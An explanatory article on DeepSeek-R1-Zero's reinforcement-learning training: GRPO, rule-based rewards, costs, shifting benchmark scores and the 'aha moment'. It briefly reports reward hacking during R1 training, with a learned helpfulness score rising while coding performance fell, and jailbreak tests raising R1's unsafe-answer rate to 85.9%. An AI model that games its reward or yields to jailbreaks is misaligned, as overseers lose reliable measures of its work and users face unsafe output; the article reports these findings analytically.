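# DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning alone, and its readability problems

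## What DeepSeek-R1-Zero is and how it was reported

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a large language model that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained it to solve problems in mathematics, programming and science by trial and error. The model wrote out attempts, a program checked the final answers, and training made the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions to imitate during this training. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose steeply and its written reasoning grew long, but it also switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, which was often hard to read.

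### The usual recipe and the missing step

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text. It has 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. A base model continues whatever text it receives. If it is given an exam question, it may answer the question or write more exam questions, because both continuations occur on the web.

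The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person, a program or another model grades them, and each update of the parameters makes highly graded answers more probable. SFT shows the model how a good answer is worded, but only if someone has already written one. Because RL provides only a score for each finished answer, the model has to produce a good answer by chance before training can reinforce it.

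Both methods can shape a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. Researchers already knew that a simple prompt like "Let's think step by step" helped models with hard problems, and that fine-tuning on written-out reasoning helped further. Writing out the reasoning helps partly because every token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so it can draw on its intermediate results.

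Developers normally apply SFT first and RL second. SFT teaches the model a serviceable style of answering by imitation, and RL then refines it, often with a reward that reflects human preferences. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped SFT and applied RL directly to the base model. Training therefore had to start from what the base model could already do. The base model got only 15.6% of attempts right on a hard school mathematics competition, but this gave the training some successes to reinforce.

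In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) left out the usual step of training on human-written reasoning because they hypothesized that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". They argue that such reasoning is slow to collect and carries human biases, and that a model trained to copy it can do no better than its examples and will not find routes to an answer that a person would not take. A later revision of DeepSeek's report adds that people who write example answers tend to leave out the reflecting and checking. Polished solutions omit dead ends, so a model that imitates them gets little practice in noticing that it has gone wrong.

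This is plausible, but DeepSeek did not test it directly. A direct test would train the same base model twice with identical RL, once after SFT on human-written reasoning and once without. DeepSeek's nearest comparison is between R1-Zero and the model it built next, which differ in several other ways, including their rewards. DeepSeek nonetheless claims in the revised report to "demonstrate" that SFT may impede exploration, which is too strong a claim. R1-Zero is evidence that a capable base model can learn to reason well without the imitation step, but not that the step does harm.

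### R1-Zero is not R1

DeepSeek released R1-Zero, an experiment, alongside DeepSeek-R1, the product that most people know. Guo and colleagues explain that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and that its narrow training left it weak at tasks such as writing and open-domain question answering. They built R1 to fix both problems, training it in several stages that alternate between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

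DeepSeek trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, although the names suggest that it started from R1-Zero. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning, then ran RL again. R1-Zero contributed to R1 mainly by supplying the text for many of these examples, though it had been trained without any itself. DeepSeek sampled R1-Zero's solutions, kept the correct and legible ones, and had people and another model rewrite them.

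News coverage often treats R1-Zero and R1 as one model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news report from September 2025, credits "pure reinforcement learning" with creating R1, a description that fits R1-Zero. The same article puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but that figure includes R1-Zero. In DeepSeek's breakdown, R1-Zero accounts for $202,000, R1's own training for $82,000 and preparing fine-tuning data for $10,000. The R1-Zero run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. The total excludes the base model, on which the company had already spent about $6 million, according to Scientific American.

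### Three accounts of one model

DeepSeek has described R1-Zero three times. It posted a technical report on 22 January 2025. On 17 September 2025, Nature published the peer-reviewed paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, with a long supplement. On 4 January 2026, DeepSeek posted a revised version of its report, which combines the Nature paper and its supplement with few changes in wording.

The January 2025 report described the method and main results but gave few details of the training settings or data. The two later accounts fill in much of this, giving the number of training steps (10,400 parameter updates), the limits on answer length, the number and type of training questions, the costs, and scores for the intermediate stages of R1. In a section of the paper's supplement on R1-Zero's "self-evolution", DeepSeek also tracks how the model's behaviour changed during training.

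Some of the additions came from peer review, and R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through it. According to Scientific American, the DeepSeek team responded to referees' comments by reducing its anthropomorphic descriptions and clarifying what data it had used. The Nature paper still includes the "aha moment", a passage in which the model interrupts itself to start again, and DeepSeek's remark about "the power and beauty of RL".

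The clarification about data matters more for R1-Zero. In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. It acknowledged that its base model was trained on web text, some of it AI-generated, and the revised report adds that some web pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI models. According to DeepSeek, the base model's mathematical and programming text also included a good deal of reasoning. The claim that R1-Zero learned without worked examples therefore holds only for its RL stage. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 was trained without OpenAI examples, but thought that other laboratories' replications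 showed DeepSeek's method could probably work without them. DeepSeek has published samples of its training data but not the full set.

The other large addition is safety evaluation, which has no section in the January 2025 report. The later accounts include an ethics statement and a full safety report, with public benchmarks, DeepSeek's own test questions, tests in 50 languages and tests against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). On DeepSeek's own questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time, and 85.9% of the time when the testers added jailbreak instructions. An external filter that screens conversations reduced those rates to 8.5% and 4.3%.

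The safety report gives these results for R1 and for models that DeepSeek compared with it, but none for R1-Zero. R1's results are a poor substitute, because DeepSeek rewarded R1 for harmlessness late in its training and did not do this for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's weights (its trained parameters) are public, and anyone who downloads them runs the model without DeepSeek's filter. None of the three accounts reports how often R1-Zero gives dangerous answers.

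### The headline scores, and two that changed

DeepSeek's main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong US secondary-school students. It has two papers of 15 questions, and each answer is a whole number, which makes marking easy. DeepSeek reported scores for pass@1 and majority voting. Pass@1 is the average share of single attempts that are correct. In majority voting, the model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

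The other tests in the January 2025 report were MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems; GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology; LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems; and Codeforces, a programming contest site that gives competitors ratings much like those in chess. For comparison, DeepSeek gave the scores of o1-0912, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

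| Test | R1-Zero, January 2025 report | R1-Zero, Nature paper and revised report | OpenAI o1-0912 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | 71.0 | 77.9 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2024, majority voting (%) | 86.7 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500, pass@1 (%) | 95.9 | 95.9 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond, pass@1 (%) | 73.3 | 75.8 | 77.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 (%) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1444 | 1843 |

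All three accounts give R1-Zero's starting score on AIME as 15.6%, but its final score is 71.0% in the January 2025 report and 77.9% in the later two. Neither of the later two explains the change or mentions the earlier figure. The reported GPQA Diamond score also changed, by 2.5 points.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. In the revised report, DeepSeek describes sampling 64 answers to each of the 30 AIME questions. Over those 1,920 attempts, the standard error from sampling is at most about 1.1 points, so running the same model again under the same conditions should not move the score by 6.9 points.

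A later checkpoint (a saved state of the model) might explain the AIME discrepancy. Guo and colleagues disclose that they doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, and that performance jumped at that point. DeepSeek may have taken the first score before the jump and the second after it. But the scores on MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are unchanged to the last digit, which would be unlikely for a model that had improved that much on AIME. Perhaps DeepSeek re-ran AIME and GPQA Diamond on a later checkpoint and carried the other numbers over. That is a guess, but if it is right, the newer column mixes results from two checkpoints. The unchanged majority-vote score is less puzzling, because on 30 questions 86.7% means 26 correct, and the score can move only in steps of 3.3 points.

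The discrepancy affects the comparison with OpenAI's o1-0912. At 71.0%, R1-Zero was slightly behind on single attempts at AIME and overtook o1-0912 only with majority voting. At 77.9%, it is ahead on both measures. It trails on GPQA Diamond with either figure, and it was far behind in programming. The supplementary analysis shows that it lost programming points mainly on the harder problems, solving 98% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems, 59% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. All these scores are out of date as a guide to what AI can do, since DeepSeek's R1-0528 update soon surpassed the original R1, as *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reported.

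The model may have seen the AIME 2024 questions in training, because they were public before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends. DeepSeek says that it took its RL mathematics questions from competitions held before 2023, and that it removed any training text sharing a run of ten words or symbols with a test question or its solution. DeepSeek concedes that this filter cannot catch paraphrases. A better check is the 2024 Chinese national high school olympiad, which took place after the base model's data ends. R1-Zero scored 88.1% on it, so leaked questions are unlikely to be the main source of its mathematical skill.

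## How it was trained: the algorithm, the rewards and the data

In each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. DeepSeek scored the 512 answers with fixed checks, then used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to adjust the model's parameters and make the better answers more likely. DeepSeek had introduced GRPO a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, and used it again for its general-purpose models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Unlike R1-Zero, those models all went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The DeepSeekMath run also cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, whereas R1-Zero could write up to 32,768, a limit DeepSeek later doubled.

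### The prompt

DeepSeek placed each question inside a short passage that a base model would naturally continue with an answer. The passage describes a conversation in which an assistant "first thinks about the reasoning process in the mind" and then replies to a user. The assistant is supposed to put its reasoning inside "think" tags and its answer inside "answer" tags. The passage ends where the assistant's reply should begin.

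DeepSeek left advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to reflect or to try a second method, out of the prompt template because it wanted to see which habits training would produce by itself. The template still asks for reasoning before the answer, so it is not completely neutral.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured how much the template matters. They gave several base models 500 competition mathematics questions and had another model judge whether each response attempted an answer. With no template, DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted an answer less often than any other model tested, and DeepSeek's template raised the rate. But the same template lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, from 38.2% to 0.0% across five tests.

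### What earns a reward

DeepSeek used fixed rules to score each answer with two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it was not. In mathematics, for instance, the model had to give its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it and compare it with a reference answer. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between the think tags.

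| Questions | Number | What the program checks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final number, expression or equation against a reference |
| Code | 17,000 | Submitted program against test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Chosen option against the correct one |
| Logic | 15,000 | Chosen option or number against a reference |

The mathematics questions range from regional contests to international olympiads. Almost half of the science questions are about chemistry. The logic set combines brain teasers from the web with generated puzzles, such as ciphers to crack. Every question is in Chinese or English.

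Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine. A program can check the answers to all the remaining questions, and the accuracy reward depends only on the answer. This makes the reward objective, but it also rewards lucky guesses. The science questions offer four to eight options, so a random guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time, whatever reasoning comes before it. Neither this reward nor the format reward depends on whether a person could follow the reasoning, and DeepSeek didn't add a reward for keeping to one language until it trained R1.

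Many RL projects score answers with a learned reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people would prefer or which are correct. DeepSeek writes in its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that it did not use one partly because retraining it takes extra computing and complicates the process. The other reason is that a long RL run may lead to reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the scoring to earn high rewards.

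DeepSeek ran into reward hacking while working on R1. Over about 700 training steps, the score from a learned model of helpfulness rose while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is weak evidence that a learned judge of mathematical answers would have failed too, because helpfulness is a much vaguer target than correctness. Guo and colleagues report that a language model judges answers well if they are short and it has a reference answer to compare them with. They had less success rewarding individual steps of the reasoning. They found it hard to define a step and to tell whether one was correct, and the learned judge of steps was also open to hacking.

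### From rewards to advantages

GRPO does not use the rewards directly. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same question, and the result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group, which is 16 for R1-Zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

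Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 use the tags properly. If each reward is worth one point, the correct answers score 2 and the wrong ones 1. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The format reward has no effect here, because every answer receives it and subtracting the mean cancels it out.

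| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, and the model learns nothing about accuracy from that question. It can still learn about format. If all 16 are wrong but only half use the tags, the tagged answers get a normalized score of +1 and the others get −1. The format reward therefore probably had most of its effect early in training, before the model used the tags every time.

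Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the Nature paper, stressed the case where every attempt is wrong in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, pointing out that the method needs a starting model that already guesses fairly well. A calculation supports his point. A model that solves a question 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 15% if it solves the question 1% of the time.

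This may explain why DeepSeek's first attempts failed. Guo and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement on AIME when they tried the method on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion did improve. They conclude that RL from a base model needs a large model. Their experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, counts against that. After about 10,000 updates, it reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Improvement may depend on how often the starting model succeeds, which both size and extra mathematical training can increase.

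Liu and colleagues criticize the division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, where rewards vary little within a group. They call this a bias and remove the division in their own version of the algorithm. The extra weight is not obviously harmful, though. Without the division, the advantages in a group with one success in 16 would add up (ignoring signs) to less than a quarter of those in an evenly split group. The division roughly doubles that share, to about half. Someone who wants the model to learn from rare successes on hard problems might prefer to keep the division.

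### The update

With the advantages in hand, DeepSeek adjusts the parameters, written $\theta$, to increase this quantity:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{old}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over questions $q$ and the answers $o_i$ sampled for them. $\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the current model writes answer $o_i$ to question $q$, and $\pi_{old}$ is the same probability for the version of the model that wrote the answer. Their ratio, $\rho_i$, starts at 1. Raising the ratio raises $J$ when the answer has a positive advantage, so the update makes that answer more probable. The update makes answers with a negative advantage less probable.

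The current and old models differ because DeepSeek samples answers in bulk. It generates 8,192 answers at a time, divides them at random into 16 batches of 512, and updates the model once with each batch. By the last batch, the model has changed 15 times since it generated the answers. Clipping limits how far these slightly outdated samples can move the model. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, making a good answer more likely stops increasing $J$ once the answer is 20% more likely than under the old model, and making a bad answer less likely stops increasing $J$ once it is 20% less likely.

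DeepSeek does not give $\varepsilon$ for R1-Zero, but it gives a very large value, 10, for the first RL stage of R1. This puts the upper limit on the probability ratio at 11 and the lower limit at −9, which has no effect because the ratio can't be negative. Clipping therefore never limits how far an update lowers the probability of a bad answer, and it limits increases for a good answer only after its probability has risen elevenfold. If DeepSeek used a similar value for R1-Zero, clipping had very little effect there too.

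The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model:

$$D_{KL} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)} - 1$$

This is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The estimate is zero when the two models give the answer the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath. If the current model is twice as likely as the reference to write a given answer, the penalty is 0.19 before multiplication by $\beta$ and about 0.0002 after it, which is very small compared with advantages of around 1.

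DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version of R1-Zero every 400 steps, or about 25 times during the run. DeepSeek explains that the model may move far from its starting point over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances stability against room to explore. As a result, the penalty soon stopped holding R1-Zero to the base model's way of writing and only slowed its drift from its recent versions. Liu and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. In their view, its purpose is to keep a model within the range where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when fixed rules determine the reward.

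It is unclear whether DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with the formula above exactly as written. The formula treats each answer as a single unit, as DeepSeek's publications on R1-Zero do. The version in DeepSeekMath works token by token and divides by the length of the answer, which can affect how long answers become. The whole-answer version would behave badly on long answers. If each token in a 5,000-token answer became just 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer would be about 148, far outside even a very generous clipping range. DeepSeek may have published a simplified formula and run something closer to the token version, but it does not say so.

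Under either version, every token in an answer shares the answer's advantage. Kambhampati objects that this rewards the dead ends in a correct answer along with the useful steps, and he thinks it "strange" to conclude from such training that the model has learned something about the process of reasoning. He is right about any single answer, but over millions of answers, a habit that makes failure more likely will appear more often in wrong answers, so training will discourage it on average. This averaging cannot remove habits that have no effect on the final answer, such as pointless detours or unreadable sentences.

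### Why there is no value model

The usual algorithm for this kind of training, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from the text written so far. An answer's advantage depends on how its reward compares with that prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward.

Omitting the value model saves considerable memory, because it is usually about as large as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts three sets of weights to keep in memory with PPO (the current model, the reference model and the value model) and two with GRPO. For R1-Zero, a value model might have meant training another network of about 671 billion parameters.

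Guo and colleagues also argue that a value model is poorly suited to long reasoning. It must predict from a partial answer whether the final one will be correct, and a model that often revises its work may later contradict what it wrote earlier. They compared PPO and GRPO on competition mathematics problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its λ setting at 0.95, the default in most public PPO code, but came close to GRPO with λ raised to 1.0.

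The setting λ controls how much PPO relies on the value model's predictions and how much on the answer's final reward. At 0.95, the final reward's direct influence shrinks by 5% with each token back from the end, so less than 1% remains 100 tokens back. Tokens earlier than that get almost all of their signal from the value model. At 1.0, the final reward reaches every token in full. PPO therefore did best when it relied least on the value model's predictions, as one would expect from DeepSeek's argument. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of task, but it suggests that GRPO needs fewer computing resources and less tuning, while a well-tuned PPO learns about as well.

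GRPO's group average is a noisy estimate of how well the model does on a question. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the noise is proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$, where $G$ is the number of answers sampled per question, so halving it takes four times as many answers. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 answers per question and R1-Zero sampled 16, so R1-Zero's averages were about twice as noisy. But each of R1-Zero's answers could be far longer, and so take far more computation to generate.

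### The run, its price and the missing data

DeepSeek set the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, to 3 × 10⁻⁶. During the run, the model wrote about 5.3 million answers. The run took 198 hours and cost $202,000, which is roughly 69 seconds and $19 per training step, or 4 cents per answer. The cost excludes the failed attempts on small models and the preparatory experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters, which DeepSeek ran on a different type of chip.

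The published numbers are not quite consistent. At 32 questions per step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, counting repeats. The four types of question in the table total 80,000, so the model should have gone through the set about four times, but DeepSeek reports 1.6 epochs (passes through the data).

Guo and colleagues also mention 8,000 bug-fixing problems, which may or may not be part of the 17,000 code questions. Adding them brings the figure down only to 3.8 passes. Also adding the 66,000 general questions and 12,000 harmlessness questions that DeepSeek describes for R1 would bring it to about two. For 1.6 to be right, the set would need 208,000 questions. Perhaps R1-Zero trained on a larger collection than DeepSeek describes, or perhaps DeepSeek counts epochs differently. The difference matters for working out how much the model learned from repeated questions.

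Outsiders cannot settle this because DeepSeek has released only samples of the data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a blog post about the Nature paper, criticizes DeepSeek for giving the number of questions it used but not their exact sources or how it collected them.

Other researchers can still try the method on their own models and questions. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their modified GRPO for 27 hours on eight chips, and it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, which is good evidence that the general method works. But nobody outside DeepSeek can rerun R1-Zero's own training, or repeat it without one type of question to see which of the model's behaviors depended on that type.

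## Longer answers and the "aha moment": what changed and why

DeepSeek never rewarded R1-Zero for writing more, but the model's answers became about eight times longer. Liu and colleagues gave 500 problems from MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 was drawn, to both the base model and the finished R1-Zero, and measured the answers in characters. They left out answers that hit the length limit, so the true averages are probably higher.

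| Average length (characters) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

The revised *DeepSeek-R1* report describes the steady rise in thinking time as something the model developed by itself, "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". The idea is that longer reasoning reached the right answer more often, so training made longer reasoning more likely.

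Extra reasoning should help most on hard problems, and R1-Zero's results on MATH fit this. MATH problems are graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. R1-Zero quickly reached 90–95% accuracy on levels 1 to 3 and stayed there, while its accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% on level 4 and from about 55% to 90% on level 5. However, the hardest problems also had the most room for improvement.

But DeepSeek did make an external modification. At step 8,200, it doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens, and both answer length and accuracy jumped. The January 2025 report left out this change. The revised report attributes the jump to the new limit, which contradicts its own claim about intrinsic adaptation, at least for the last fifth of the run.

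An answer that hits the limit before stating its result earns no accuracy reward, even if the reasoning was heading the right way, so training under the old limit probably discouraged very long attempts. Raising the limit probably allowed some of them to finish and earn the reward. But the limit stayed fixed until step 8,200, so the increase cannot explain the growth in answer length before then.

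### The "aha" passage

DeepSeek's best-known evidence of a change in reasoning is a passage by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$, where $a > 1$. The model squares both sides, isolates the remaining root, squares again and gets

$$x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0.$$

After an omission in the excerpt, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It proposes to go over the problem again step by step, returns to the original equation and starts squaring both sides. The excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer.

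The algebra before the interruption is correct, and the model repeats the same squaring steps when it restarts. The omitted lines may contain a mistake, but the model does not identify or fix one in the part that DeepSeek published.

The difficult part of the problem comes after this equation, which factors into

$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0.$$

It has four real roots, but only one satisfies the original equation, because squaring can introduce false solutions. Adding all four is a tempting mistake that gives zero. The one real solution is $x = (\sqrt{4a - 3} - 1)/2$. With $a = 3$, this gives $x = 1$, which matches $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}} = 1$.

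In the excerpt, R1-Zero shifts to a conversational tone and interrupts itself, but it doesn't correct any error. A useful check would have been to test the roots in the original equation. R1-Zero may have done this later, but the excerpt doesn't show it.

### Counting reflective words

DeepSeek also counted words that suggest reflection in the model's answers across training. Three people chose the words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their combined count rose 5- to 7-fold. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this sudden rise the "aha moment" and infers that the model learned different forms of reflection at different stages.

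Guo and colleagues do not seem to have adjusted their counts of reflective words for answer length. The scales on their plots run up to 14,000 reflective words and 1,400 uses of "wait", which look like raw totals, and they mention no adjustment in the text. An answer eight times as long will contain about eight times as many uses of "but" and "however" even if the style of reasoning is the same. The answers that Liu and colleagues measured grew about eightfold, so R1-Zero may have used reflective words no more often per page than the base model did. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different questions.

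Longer answers alone cannot explain the rise of "wait" from almost nothing. But the word became frequent at about the time DeepSeek doubled the length limit. The new limit may have encouraged restarting, because an answer that started over could still finish and earn its reward. DeepSeek does not discuss the timing. A second run with a constant limit would test this explanation.

Word counts can also miss reflection. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's general method to ten other base models. For one of them, DeepSeek-Math-7B, the researchers counted keywords and also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find behaviors such as checking a result. The keywords stayed rare while GPT-4o found more and more checking. When the researchers read the answers, they found checks that used none of the keywords, such as recalculating an intermediate result.

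More reflection doesn't necessarily mean better answers either. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of a set of questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, then compared the answers with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly, which would make reflection look less useful than it is.

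### What the base model already did

DeepSeek-V3-Base already showed some reflection before any RL, so R1-Zero's training did not have to create it from scratch. Liu and colleagues gave the base model their 500 questions in DeepSeek's own template and found a fair number of reflective answers. In one, the model writes "Aha!" when it spots a trigonometric identity. In another, about Pascal's triangle, it breaks off a calculation with "Wait, I'm overthinking", tries again and writes down a correct formula. The published part of R1-Zero's restart does not get as far.

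Liu and colleagues confirm that reflection became more frequent with training. Their main measure overstates how often the base model reflected, because it counts a question if even one of eight answers contains reflection. Still, the base model already showed some reflection that RL could amplify.

The habit probably came from the base model's web text, which included worked-out reasoning and answers by OpenAI models. R1-Zero may therefore have been reviving reasoning it had absorbed from other AI systems. DeepSeek responds with an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so it could not have been trained on that model's output. After RL, it outscored the instruction-tuned version on AIME 2024 and, by 18.1% to 4.6%, on AIME 2025, which did not exist when Alibaba trained the model.

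That is good evidence that the gains in accuracy don't depend on copying OpenAI's reasoning models. It is weaker evidence about reflection, because DeepSeek reports only scores for this model, and people were writing "wait" and "let me check" on the web long before 2024.

The ten models of Zeng and colleagues give a broader test. They range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, Meta's Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. The researchers trained each on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers and none for format. Accuracy rose in all ten and length in nine, but the reasoning changed in different ways:

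| Base model | Average score before and after RL (%) | Change in reasoning, as judged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 → 49.6 | Checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about half of answers |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3 → 29.2 | Checking and listing of cases rose 3- to 4-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 → 22.0 | Checking and listing of cases rose 3- to 4-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 → 55.2 | Common from the start, with little change |
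| Mistral-7B | 5.3 → 18.6 | Rare throughout |

Most of the Qwen2.5 models wrote longer answers and scored higher without reflecting noticeably more, although the two smallest began to check their work more often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the only model whose answers did not get longer, is also in this series. Most early attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Qwen2.5 models, so they were poorly suited to observing how reflection emerges. Liu and colleagues found that these models always answer questions even without a template, and suspect that Alibaba had already trained them on questions paired with answers.

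Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that RL can make reflection common in a model that hardly showed it before. GPT-4o, which judged the answers, may have overcounted good habits because it was prompted to "actively identify and emphasize" them and because longer answers offer more places to find one. DeepSeek-Math-7B's answers grew about fourfold, from around 300 tokens to over 1,200, and its checking increased by about as much, so length might explain that increase. Length is a much less likely explanation for Mistral's rise from almost none to half.

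Zeng and colleagues also ran the comparison that DeepSeek had not, applying identical RL to the same base model, Mistral-Small-24B, with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions raised the model's score at first, but after RL it was less accurate and checked its work less than the version without SFT. When the fine-tuning used a general set of example answers, the best average score within 100 rounds of RL fell from 49.6% without SFT to 44.6% after 20 steps of SFT and 34.0% after 4,000. This supports DeepSeek's view that imitation can restrict exploration, though only for one model and a short RL run. It doesn't show that imitating long, reflective reasoning would do the same harm.

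### Does size decide it?

DeepSeek's failed attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters show that answers can get longer without any benefit. These models wrote longer answers but tended to repeat themselves and did not improve on AIME.

DeepSeek attributes its small models' lack of improvement on AIME to their size, but the results of Zeng and colleagues suggest that the choice of test was part of the problem. Even their smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, raised its average score from 12.1% to 20.9%. Llama-3.1-8B doubled its average score but got 0.2% on AIME both before and after training. If DeepSeek's small models improved on easier problems, AIME would not have shown it.

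The length of a model's answers also depends partly on the difficulty of its training questions. Mistral-7B learned from easy problems, but on hard ones it rarely earned a reward, and its answers became longer without becoming more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B did best on hard problems, and on the easiest set its answers got shorter. Developers choose the questions, so their difficulty is another external influence that DeepSeek's account of "intrinsic adaptation" leaves out.

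### Did the algorithm favor long answers?

Liu and colleagues propose that GRPO itself lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. The version in DeepSeekMath divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which spreads the advantage more thinly over a longer answer. Take the earlier example in which 4 of 16 answers are correct:

| Answer | Advantage | Per token, 1,000-token answer | Per token, 10,000-token answer |
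|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.00173 | +0.000173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.00058 | −0.000058 |

Each token of the long wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Training therefore suppresses short wrong answers faster than long ones, and those that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favors short ones.

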